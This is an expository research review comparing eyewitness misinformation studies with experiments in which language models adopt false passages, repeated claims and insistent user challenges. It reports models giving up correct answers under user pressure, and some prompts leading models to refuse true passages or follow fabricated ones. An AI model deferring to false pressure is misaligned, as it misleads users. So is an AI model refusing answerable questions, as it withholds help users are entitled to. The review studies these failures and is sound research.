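The strongest evidence against a general repetition bias comes from arithmetic problems. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis gave models two messages proposing the same wrong answer. If each message alone would have moved the log-odds by 10, two different messages together moved them by roughly 13 to 16 instead of 20. When the second message was an exact repeat, the models largely ignored it. An ideal reasoner would treat a repeat in much the same way, but would give full weight to a second independent message. However, these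 models had no competing text to weigh against the repeated one, and they could work on the problem themselves.

### Many passages against an original answer

Because these experiments use invented people, they don't show whether repetition can override something a model already knows. Earlier studies suggested that it could. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of work from 2022, models that retrieve many supporting passages almost stop relying on stored knowledge. In 2024, Jin and colleagues found that models tend to follow the majority when passages disagree, as did Xie and colleagues. But the majority in these studies usually had more text as well as more sources, the same problem that O'Donnell and colleagues found in the research on co-witnesses.

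The pattern also doesn't always hold. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) describes a setting in which mentioning a value more often didn't make a model more likely to choose it, though the repeats were within one slot of a document rather than across several documents.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared repetition with independent support when the model did have an original answer. It used contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. On 200 of them, four models received up to ten documents that all opposed their original answer. The documents were either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. The models changed their answers on 63% to 68% of questions after the different pages and on 70% to 77% after the paraphrases.

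All four models were more likely to switch after the paraphrases, but with only one or two documents, the different pages were more persuasive. A single paraphrase repeats nothing, so it should work about as well as a single original page. GPT-4o's rewriting may therefore have changed how convincing the text was, which weakens the comparison. In contrast, a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues also cite, found that duplicates and paraphrases barely improved models' accuracy on fictional questions, while more varied documents improved it a lot.

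Naphade found that paraphrases had much less effect when the context already contained one document on each side, although in some smaller models they still outweighed the different pages. Asking the models to reason made almost no difference, but they had already given a first answer by then, so this doesn't show whether reasoning before answering would matter.

Since the questions are contested, these switches aren't overrides of known facts. Metales and colleagues come closer to testing such overrides, because they used false claims about well-known facts. Without any report, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted 6% to 7% of these claims. They accepted 16% to 31% after three identical copies of a report, and 25% to 51% after three differently worded versions. The same models accepted at least 76% of claims about invented people after three copies, so stored knowledge gave considerable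 protection. The published figures don't include results for known facts after only one report, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from repetition and how much from seeing any report.

### How close are the human and model results?

O'Donnell's participants and Schuster's models both responded strongly to repetition and hardly at all to additional sources. But the experiments measured different things. The participants had seen the event and took a memory test when they could no longer see the interviews. Someone might choose "City Towers" because the name felt familiar and they had forgotten who said it. The models had no original answer, and every table and username was still in their context, so forgetting the source can't explain their choices.

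A series of experiments by Weaver and colleagues, which O'Donnell and colleagues describe, is a closer match. People read opinions from named members of a focus group and then estimated what the whole group thought. They judged an opinion to have more support when one member had stated it three times, even though the names showed it was the same person each time. So people can overcount repetition even when they know who is speaking. But they were estimating a group's opinion, not choosing between two accounts of a fact.

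O'Donnell and colleagues also didn't vary how credible the witnesses were, so their results can't show whether repetition outweighs credibility. For evidence of that in people, Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Begg and colleagues, in which repetition made statements seem truer even when their source was not credible. The similarity between people and models on the number of sources is less certain. It holds for Schuster's tables, but two of the four models in the news experiment were much more likely to follow three outlets than one outlet repeated three times.

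## Do warnings help?

Warning witnesses that an account may contain errors usually makes them less likely to repeat those errors. Language models respond to warnings too, but the rest of the prompt can cancel or reverse the benefit. When Lai and Huang asked models to check a passage before using it, the rate at which one model adopted false answers rose from 33.9% to 87.0%, apparently because the prompt also told it to base its answer on the passage.

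### Warnings to witnesses

Warnings can come before the post-event information (prewarnings) or after it, usually just before the memory test (postwarnings). They can be general, stating only that the account may contain mistakes, or specific, identifying the doubtful details. Experimenters can also reveal the real purpose of the experiment, which psychologists call enlightenment, or discredit the source, as Dodd and Bradshaw did when they attributed their questions to the guilty driver's lawyer.

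According to Smołka and Rubínová, enlightenment works especially well. This fits the idea that part of the misinformation effect comes from participants misunderstanding the task.

Blank and Launay found that a postwarning cuts the misinformation effect by more than half on average across 155 results from 25 studies, but the effect disappeared in some studies and remained clear in others. Postwarnings matter most in practice, because a police officer usually meets a witness after the witness has talked to other people or read the news.

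A postwarning can't change how people took in the false details, so it must change how they answer. A prewarning could do both. Karanian and colleagues tested one in their burglary experiment. Before 21 participants heard the retelling of the film, the experimenters told them that nobody had been able to verify it and that they should answer only from what they had seen. Another 22 participants heard the retelling without a warning. These are the shares of correct answers on the final test:

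| | Retelling gave the true detail | Retelling was vague | Retelling gave a false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 63% | 37% |
| Prewarning | 78% | 64% | 59% |

Compared with a vague retelling, a false detail lowered unwarned participants' scores by 26 points and warned participants' scores by only 5. Warned participants chose the false detail 29% of the time, versus 52% for unwarned participants.

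Karanian and colleagues scanned participants' brains during the retelling to find out what a prewarning changes at that stage. Warned people might notice the false details and remember that those details came from the retelling, or they might pay less attention to the whole retelling.

The scans gave some support to both ideas. In warned participants, a right frontal region that helps people remember where information came from was more active, but only during sentences with false details. A region on the left involved in attention was less active throughout. More activity in the first region and less in the second were associated with better accuracy on the falsified details (correlations of 0.42 and −0.32). These regions have many other functions, though, and 43 people is a small sample for correlations of this size.

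Reading times support the first idea. Karanian and colleagues cite an experiment by Greene and co-workers in which people warned beforehand spent longer reading the misleading account and later made fewer errors. People who had stopped paying attention would presumably have read faster.

### Do warned people also reject the truth?

A warning can lead a reader to accept fewer falsehoods either by making them trust the whole account less or by helping them tell true details from false ones. Only the second is a real improvement. Suppose an account contains 100 true and 100 false details, and an unwarned reader accepts 80 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones, judging 130 of the 200 correctly. If a warning only lowers trust, the reader might accept 60 true details and 30 false ones, which is still 130 correct judgments. If the warning improves discernment, the reader might accept 80 true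 details and 30 false ones, which raises the total to 150.

Some studies have found that warnings can lead people to reject true details. Smołka and Rubínová describe a 2007 study by Echterhoff, Groll and Hirst in which warned participants rejected some details of the event that the later account had reported correctly. Echterhoff and colleagues called this the tainted truth effect, because the suspect account had tainted the true details it contained.

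In the burglary experiment, the prewarning mostly helped people tell true details from false ones. It removed most of the harm from false details and kept most of the benefit from true ones. Hearing a true detail raised accuracy by 19 points in unwarned people and by 14 in warned people. The 5-point difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of benefit.

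Smołka and Rubínová's own results are less encouraging. After the co-witness's account of the first surveillance mission, they warned some participants that people's reports can contain mistakes and told them to rely on their own memory. The warning made no significant difference when people had to recall details themselves. On a multiple-choice test, it reduced how often people chose entirely new false details from 24.5% to 15.5%, but hardly changed how often they chose false details that came from one of the other missions (17% and 15.5%).

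A warning about other people's reports is less useful for details that participants had actually seen. Unwarned people also chose the new details more often on this test, so a warning could reduce those choices by more.

The warning did not significantly raise the number of correct answers on any test, and there are signs of a tainted truth effect. On the multiple-choice test, people who had heard a true detail outscored people who had heard a vague description by 16 points without the warning and by 7.5 points with it. The planned analysis found no significant loss on true details, but a second analysis gave some support for such a loss.

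Warnings may also help people judge their own memories. Warned participants in this experiment were less overconfident. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) reports that instructions meant to alert witnesses to misinformation reduced the effect and made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Lower trust alone could reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't make confident answers more likely to be right than hesitant ones.

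### Asking a model to check the passage

Lai and Huang's benchmark makes the same comparison possible for models, because it has both a true and a false passage for every question. They used eight main prompts:

| Prompt | Instruction | Which source wins a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No context | Answer without a passage | Stored knowledge |
| Context only | Use nothing but the passage | Passage |
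| Baseline | Use both sources, and note that the passage may be incorrect | Stored knowledge |
| Verify | Check the passage, then answer from it or decline to answer | Passage |
| Passage-first | Prefer the passage, with no check | Passage |
| Soft | Weigh the passage against your own knowledge | Stored knowledge |
| Adversarial-Aware | The passage may be deliberately misleading, so trust your own knowledge | Stored knowledge |
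| Knowledge-Anchor | Answer from your own knowledge first, then compare | Stored knowledge |

Baseline already includes a mild warning that a passage may be wrong, so none of these comparisons tests a warning against no warning at all. Even with that warning, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini adopted about 80% of the false answers on 1,827 questions about events from before their training cutoffs.

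Verify made all five models worse on these questions. The adoption rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0% in o4-mini, from 42.7% to 74.8% in GPT-5.1, and by 6 to 10 points in the other three. For example, Joe Biden had picked Xavier Becerra to lead the US health department, and o4-mini gave that answer under Baseline even after a passage that named Julián Castro. Under Verify, with the same passage, it answered Castro.

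The increase was largest on questions that the models could answer without a passage. These are the override rates:

| Model | Baseline | Verify | Adversarial-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |

The check in Verify was a poor test of truth. Lai and Huang told the models to check whether the passage was relevant, consistent and sufficient to answer the question, and a fluent invented news report meets all three criteria. Models could use their own knowledge to spot "obvious contradictions", but if the passage failed the check, they had to decline to answer rather than answer from that knowledge.

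Explicitly asking for the comparison didn't help much either. Lai and Huang chose 31 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage and under Baseline, but wrongly under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, say whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict. The models that adopted wrong logic-puzzle solutions had also failed to use what they knew, but they had recognised the errors when asked.

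Verify also lowered accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and nearly all the lost answers became refusals. On 186 questions that it had answered correctly with either passage under Baseline, GPT-5.1 now gave the false passage's answer and refused to answer when given the true passage. o4-mini did the same on the caucus question, answering "Freedom First Caucus" after the false passage and giving no answer after the true one. This is worse than a general distrust of passages, which would have led the models to reject the false ones too.

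The passages may partly explain this result. On questions about later events, which the models mostly couldn't answer without a passage, four of the six models gave the false passage's answer more often under Baseline than the true passage's. The false passages may therefore state their answers more plainly. An automatic check confirmed that every true passage contained the right answer, but a passage can contain a name without making clear that it answers the question. If the true passages are less clear in this way, a model with strict instructions to demand sufficient evidence would reject more of them.

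### Was it the check or the priority?

Verify combines a check with a rule that the passage comes first. To separate the two, Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026. These are the adoption rates for false answers:

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
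| Soft | 94.6% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 69.0% |
| Passage-first | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Verify | 92.2% | 79.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |

Telling the models to prefer the passage raised the adoption rate in all five, and switching from that instruction to Verify lowered it in all five. The instruction therefore seems to cause the harm, and the check in Verify seems to undo some of it. In o4-mini, the instruction added 15.1 points and the check removed only 1.8.

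This comparison doesn't fully explain the results on older events. Passage-first lets models fall back on their own knowledge if the passage is insufficient, but Verify requires them to decline, so the lower rates under Verify may come from that difference rather than from the check. By themselves, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about later events, so they had little stored knowledge to override. Lai and Huang did not run Passage-first on the older events, where Verify did the most harm.

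Results from two other checking prompts suggest that even a conditional priority rule can increase adoption of false passages. Lai and Huang told o4-mini to judge whether the passage was reliable, then use the passage if it was and its own knowledge if it wasn't. Its adoption rate was 89.5% with a short version of the prompt and 93.0% with a longer one, both above the 82.3% under Baseline. If a model can't tell that a passage is false, this instruction in effect tells it to use the passage.

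### A warning that puts stored knowledge first

The Adversarial-Aware prompt gives a much stronger warning than Baseline. It tells the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading, that a passage contradicting its knowledge is probably wrong, and that its knowledge takes precedence. On the older events, this prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that models had given under Baseline but lost under Verify, including 546 of 552 for GPT-5.1. With true passages, every model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its Baseline accuracy.

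The restoration figures overstate the warning's effect. They cover only questions that models had answered correctly under Baseline, which also favoured stored knowledge, so most of the recovery may come from dropping the rule that the passage takes priority. The figures do show that the original answers were still available, as the coexistence account predicts.

Baseline is the fairer comparison. Relative to it, the override rate fell by 8 points in o4-mini, where it was already low, and by 20 to 33 points in the other four models. That is a large benefit from a few sentences. But in GPT-4.1 mini, the context still overrode more than half of the correct stored answers.

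The warning also seems to have helped the models distinguish true passages from false ones, since they didn't just follow every passage less often. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't answer 1,076 of these questions without a passage. On those, the warning cut its adoption of false answers from 91.6% to 68.6%. If the warning had made it equally less likely to follow true passages, it should have lost enough correct answers on the same questions to lower its overall accuracy with true passages by about 14 points. That accuracy changed by less than one point. The model may have stored more information about these events than it showed on the single attempt that Lai and Huang gave it.

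It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the warning and how much from the firmer rule about which source to follow. The human studies have a similar problem. Karanian and colleagues, and Smołka and Rubínová, told warned participants both that an account might be wrong and that they should rely on their own memory. Unwarned participants knew that the test was about the original event, but they were not told as explicitly to ignore the account.

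### Where the falsehood appears, and which models respond

A chat model receives a conversation divided into turns, some labelled as the user's and some as the assistant's, meaning its own. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested whether a false paragraph has more influence in one kind of turn than in the other. They put it in the same message as the question, in a separate user message, or in an assistant message, as if the model had supplied the document itself. These are the override rates on multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions:

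| Model | Same message as the question | Assistant's turn | Separate user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 27.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.2% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

Every model except Qwen followed the paragraph more often when it came from the user than from the assistant. Post-training seems to cause this preference. Before post-training, all four open models followed the paragraph most often in the assistant's turn, but afterward three of the four followed it most often in a separate user message. In Llama 3 8B, the override rate fell from 66.4% to 47.0% for the assistant's turn and rose from 52.3% to 77.3% for a separate user message. The preference for the user's turn shrank in most models when Han and colleagues made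 the false text longer.

The researchers then added a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's override rate fell by an average of 69.1% and GPT-4o mini's by 20.1%, while the four open models hardly changed. The paper's text gives these as percentage points, but they must be relative reductions because GPT-4o's rate was never above 55.6% without the warning. That would leave GPT-4o's rate at roughly 14%.

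Without the warning, the system prompt instructed the models to answer "based on the document", and they had to pick one of the options. Some of the original overrides probably happened because the models were following these instructions. The sentence added as a warning also allowed them to contradict the document.

Han and colleagues suggest that proprietary models follow system prompts more strictly. The smaller models may instead have followed the warning but failed to detect the errors. The warning applied only if the document appeared incorrect, and in tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o detected far more false passages than Llama 3 8B did. Size or general ability probably matters more than whether a model is open. The open models in Han's study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which are also open, responded strongly to Lai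 and Huang's warning.

Guo and colleagues found that attributing a suggestion to a malicious actor weakened its influence on small models but didn't remove it. The attribution didn't require the models to find the error themselves. Han and colleagues gave their models only false paragraphs, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4o became more discerning or would have rejected true documents too.

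### Sceptical agents

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model work on a problem together, and a false document given to one copy can mislead the others. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) set up debates between three agents and gave a false passage to one, two or all three. None was instructed to deceive. The agents discussed a commonsense puzzle, a moral judgment or a factual question, then voted on an answer or took the last speaker's answer as the consensus.

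In some debates, the researchers added a sentence to every agent's instructions, saying that any extra information might be unreliable and that the agent should verify it against its own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points with voting and 28 with consensus. The false passages had lowered accuracy by 14 to 47 points, so the warning recovered only part of the loss.

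When only one of the three agents had the false passage, the warning helped mainly on the commonsense puzzles, by 6 to 10 points. On many other questions, the two agents without the passage already outvoted the one that had it.

Becker and colleagues also tested the warning with true passages and with no passage. With voting, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points, and no change was significant. They conclude that developers can use the warning without knowing whether a document is reliable. But each test used only 98 to 148 questions, so a loss of several points could easily have gone undetected.

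The researchers also tested a more elaborate safeguard, which did worse. A separate verifier agent read the debate, listed every claim that the question itself didn't support, and assessed whether each seemed plausible. Its report changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 to 8 points in two of the three models. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the timing, since the agents had already stated their solutions. The verifier's task may also have been too broad, because even true facts counted as unsupported if they came from outside the question.

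### When a model has nothing else to trust

Distrusting a text helps only if a model has a better source for its answer. On events after their training cutoffs, models mostly have no stored answer, and there Verify looks much more like a plain loss of trust. These are the changes from Baseline to Verify on all 1,802 questions about later events, in percentage points:

| Model | False answers adopted | Correct answers with a true passage |
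|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 | −19.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −12.0 | −19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.7 | −8.9 |
| o4-mini | +13.7 | −2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −10.7 | −15.6 |

All six models gave up more correct answers than false ones. Claude stopped adopting the false answer on 247 questions, but it answered only 4 of them correctly and declined to answer the other 243. Declining is often better than repeating a falsehood, especially in medicine or law, but it will frustrate a user who has just supplied a correct news report.

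Adversarial-Aware had a better tradeoff, though Lai and Huang tested it on later events only with o4-mini. The model adopted false answers 7.1 percentage points less often than under Baseline, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. Soft reduced the adoption of false answers by 13.3 points, but nobody measured its effect on accuracy with true passages. Knowledge-Anchor, which tells the model to settle on its own answer before considering the passage, raised the adoption rate for false answers from 82.3% to 84.1%.

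A test with photographs more directly separates lower trust from better answers. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) showed five models street photographs from 30 cities and asked where each one was taken. The user's message also named a place between 0.5 and 6 kilometres away. This hint was true but imprecise, so a model that repeated it would usually be wrong. The researchers then warned the models that the user's location might be inaccurate and told them to rely mainly on the image.

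Models could usually place photographs from some of the 109 sites within a kilometre without a hint. At these recognisable sites, the warning cut the share of answers that repeated the hint from 18.7% to 12.6%, and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.2%. At the other sites, repetition fell even further, from 29.4% to 21.0%, but accuracy barely changed (22.6% to 23.0%) because the models had nothing better than the hint to base an answer on.

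The benefit of the warning also depended on the model's ability. At the recognisable sites, the warning raised accuracy by 6.5 points in the larger of two Qwen models and 6.2 in Claude Opus 5, but by only 0.4 in Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the five. The warning also made answers vaguer. The share that identified a particular building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%, as models named a neighbourhood instead.

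Zhang and Wang also tried to make three of the models examine the image more closely by requiring them to fill in a checklist of visible evidence, such as architecture, vegetation and writing, before answering. The models almost always completed it, but their accuracy did not improve significantly at either kind of site, and they repeated the hint about as often as without the checklist.

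## Do answering first and the passage of time change the outcome?

Witnesses who answer questions about an event before hearing a false account of it can become more likely to repeat the false details. Answering first tends to make language models less likely to accept opposing information. In a 2025 experiment, one model changed its answer after opposing advice 85.0% of the time when that answer was hidden from it, but only 39.2% of the time when the answer was visible. Delay also has a different effect, because a model's stored knowledge doesn't fade over time as a witness's memory does.

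### Misinformation after a delay

Loftus and colleagues showed 648 students the slides of the red Datsun and tested them immediately or after 20 minutes, one day, two days or a week. Some students answered the questionnaire right after the slides and others just before the test. Averaged over the four delays, misled students chose the correct sign 46% of the time when they had answered the questionnaire early and 31.5% when they had answered it late, with 96 students in each group.

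This comparison changes two things at once. When the questionnaire came late, the memory of the sign had had longer to fade and the false detail was fresher. Loftus and her co-authors admitted that a better design would vary the two intervals separately. They would have needed nearly three times as many students, and their colleagues were already unhappy about how fast the experiments were using up the department's volunteers.

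The late-questionnaire groups give clearer evidence because they always read the false detail just before the test. Their accuracy still fell as the delay grew. Loftus and colleagues presumed that a weaker memory is easier to alter. But students who read nothing about the sign were already scoring at chance after two days, so by then most of the misled students probably had no memory of it left to alter and may have just used the only information they had.

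A false detail introduced early lost its influence over time. Misled students who were tested immediately scored well below chance, but those tested a week later scored close to chance, apparently because they had forgotten both the sign and the question.

Even when the questionnaire didn't mention a sign, students who answered it early unexpectedly did about 15 points better after 20 minutes and after a day than those who answered it late. Loftus and colleagues suggest that the questions made students go over the accident, which refreshed their memory of the sign.

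### Recalling the event first

*Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, 2009) found that an early memory test made witnesses more suggestible, although going over an event might be expected to strengthen their memory and protect them. In the study, 36 students watched about 40 minutes of the first episode of the television series *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about it, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant (a syringe), while the other half played Tetris.

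About 25 minutes later, everyone heard an eight-minute recap. It gave eight of the 24 details correctly, left out eight and changed eight. For example, the syringe became a chloroform rag. On the final test, students who had answered the early questions reported the false details about 20 percentage points more often than the Tetris players. The difference was about the same in 60 older adults with an average age of about 73.

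Chan and colleagues considered two explanations. The early questions may make people listen more closely when the recap reaches those details, so they learn the false versions better. Alternatively, recalling a memory may leave it open to change until the brain stores it again.

In another experiment, they told 48 students to report everything they remembered for each question, whether or not it was right. Students who had taken the early test reported false details 21 percentage points more often than the others, but recalled the true versions about as often (54% against 52%). This supports the first explanation, since the early test had clearly improved learning of the false details. Gordon and Thomas (2013), in *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm*, also link the effect to better learning of information presented after a test.

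The evidence for the second explanation is weaker. The early test raised correct recall by 13 points on details that the recap left out, but hardly raised it on details that the recap falsified. Recalled memories may have been easier to disrupt, as Chan and colleagues tentatively conclude, but the better-learned false details may also have interfered with recall of the true ones.

Early recall therefore helps with details that nobody later misreports. The type of recall may also matter. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Lane and co-workers in which people recalled the event freely, without specific questions, and did not become more suggestible. These people may never have mentioned the details that the experimenters later changed, so nothing would have drawn their attention to the false versions.

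A warning can still help after an early test. In the burglary experiment by Karanian and colleagues, every participant took an early test, and the warning removed most of the harm from misinformation. Because the experiment had no untested group, it can't show whether warned witnesses do better with or without an early test.

### Order and distance in a model's context

Waiting doesn't weaken a model's stored knowledge. The closest equivalent to a delay is the amount of text between a false claim and the question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that adding unrelated text between them made some models follow the claim more and others less.

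The order of the texts has a more consistent effect. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, asked six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters 920 yes-or-no health questions. They supplied web pages that supported the right or the wrong answer, for example on whether vaping is harmful:

| Pages in the context | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
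| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% |

All six models did better when the correct page came first. The advantage was 19 points for Phi-4 and only 2 for Qwen3.5-9B. Swapping the same two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. With the correct page first, the models were on average about as accurate as with no pages at all, so the second page cancelled the benefit of the first. (These averages include questions that the models couldn't answer without a page, so they don't give override rates.)

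Other studies find an advantage for the first text, though its size varies. Naphade gave models one document on each side of a contested question. The models kept their original answer more often when the document supporting it came first, but for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 3.5%. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 reliably favoured whichever item came first, but the strength of this preference varied at least fivefold depending on how the items were presented.

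In the experiment by Loftus and colleagues, misinformation misled witnesses more when it was more recent. The models' preference for earlier text probably has little to do with forgetting. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that a model that processes text strictly from left to right recalled the start of a list best, while T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, did not show this advantage. The paper attributes the preference for early items largely to this difference in design.

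### When the model can see its own answer

A model's earlier answer is also part of the context, unless someone removes it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer and its confidence, then asked again without that answer in the context. This is impossible with people, because researchers can't erase their memory of having answered.

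The questions were about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Before the second attempt, the prompt reported advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. (The other model didn't exist.) The first answer either stayed in the conversation or was hidden behind "xx". When the advice opposed the first answer, the models changed their minds at these rates:

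| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Three of the four models changed their answers much less often when their earlier answers were visible. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that models follow the context less once they have given an answer. GPT-4o also tended to keep its visible answer when the prompt contained no advice, changing it 0.7% of the time compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden, but opposing advice removed nearly all of this effect.

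The rates include first answers that were wrong, so they aren't override rates. Kumaran and colleagues aimed for questions the models would answer correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so many of the first answers were uncertain.

Gemma 3 12B wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, it changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time, but when the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma should have given more weight to another model's answer, which could be new evidence, than to its own, which it could work out again.

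With its answer hidden, Gemma was far too easy to sway. An ideal reasoner gives up an answer only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. This table compares that rule with the confidence below which Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, so never | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
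| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually deferred to an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% on a two-way question, which is no better than chance, unless Gemma's confidence in its own answer was at least 77%. Across all the stated accuracies, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. A general tendency to defer to advice would have exaggerated the effects of both kinds.

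Answering first therefore protects a model for a reason that didn't apply to the students who watched *24*. Their early test changed how well they learned the recap. A model doesn't need to learn the contradicting text, because all of it is in the context when the model answers. The model's first answer has an effect only if it is also in the context.

People do show a similar attachment to their choices in other tasks. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people first decided roughly which way a field of dots was moving. When they then estimated the exact direction, their estimates were biased toward that decision. The comparison with the models would be fairer if witnesses could see their first answers while they read the false account.

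### Repeated challenges

Users often challenge a model more than once. The FlipFlop experiment of 2023 found that models became less accurate when their answers were challenged, and the FARM study of 2024 used persuasive conversations to mislead models on questions they had first answered correctly. More recently, researchers have also tested whether a model recovers afterwards.

In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user argues for a wrong answer over several turns, from a weak suggestion to strong insistence, and then takes it back. One question is whether toads are frogs (they are), and the user insists that they are different species. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set.

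The models often continued to favor the wrong answer after the user stopped insisting on it. On one question set, the user's insistence raised the average probability that Mistral 7B assigned to the wrong answer from 9% to 92%. When the user then asked it to ignore the earlier messages, the probability fell only to 75%. Mistral answered incorrectly on 80.4% of the questions that it could answer without the conversation. On the other question set, the probability for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 10% to 93%, then fell to 11% after the request to ignore the earlier messages.

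Shnaidman counted a recovery only if a model's answers came close to its original ones on five measures. A retraction from the user ("I was wrong earlier") led to recovery in 2 of the 14 combinations, and asking the model to check its answer did so in 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11. Deleting the conversation worked in all 14, which is unsurprising because the prompt is then almost the same as at the start.

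Deleting only part of the conversation is more informative. In five of the worst-affected combinations, the full conversation made the wrong answer 46 points more probable than before. Removing the most insistent message reduced the increase to 41 points, and removing the two most insistent reduced it to 28. The increase disappeared only when Shnaidman removed every message that pushed the wrong answer. Neutral conversations had no such effect, so length alone can't explain the increase.

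A retraction may fail because it withdraws only the user's claim. The conversation still contains the model's replies agreeing with that claim, and the latitude experiment suggests that a model can be less likely to change its position once it has stated it. Shnaidman acknowledges that the study can't separate the two influences.

### After the model has given in

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, come closer to separating them. They began with facts that a model had given correctly in two different wordings. A user then contradicted the model up to four times, the last time by appealing to an authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several independent ways.

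How often a model adopted the false answer was a poor predictor of whether it later returned to the correct one. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of these facts, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so on 92.5%. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama answered correctly in 24 of 300 cases and DeepSeek in all 62.

For 46 of Llama's failures, Dutta and colleagues kept the final question fixed and changed only what came before it:

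| What remained of the conversation | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 16 |
| The original question and Llama's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral reply | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

Llama still had the knowledge, as it would if the two answers coexist, but the conversation kept the model from using it. The difference between 16 and 42 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same comparison showed no reliable difference in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Llama's own correct answer gave no extra protection here, unlike in the latitude experiment, although the gap between 32 and 41 could be due to chance.

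The outcome also depended on how the remaining messages presented the false claim. Across 167 saved conversations, several models repeated the false answer in 70 cases when the history asserted it and included their own agreement, and in 13 when the history presented it as an unverified quotation. The second version is partly a warning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own agreement either.

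Distance may help a model recover. In a version with milder disagreement, Llama gave the right answer in 24 of 47 cases immediately after adopting the false one, in 33 after five exchanges about neutral matters, and in 39 in a fresh conversation. This is a small sample from one model, but it shows a clear contrast with the witnesses who were misled early. When a false claim stops influencing a model, the right answer is still available. The misinformation also stopped influencing the witnesses, but after a week they could only guess because they had lost the original memory too.

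Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the same arguments were spread over several turns than when they all came in the last message. The difference was 9.5 points for Llama, which could be chance, and close to zero for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Twelve newly written challenges persuaded the three models 13 to 29 points less often, on average, than the standard one, so the rates above 90% come from an unusually effective wording.

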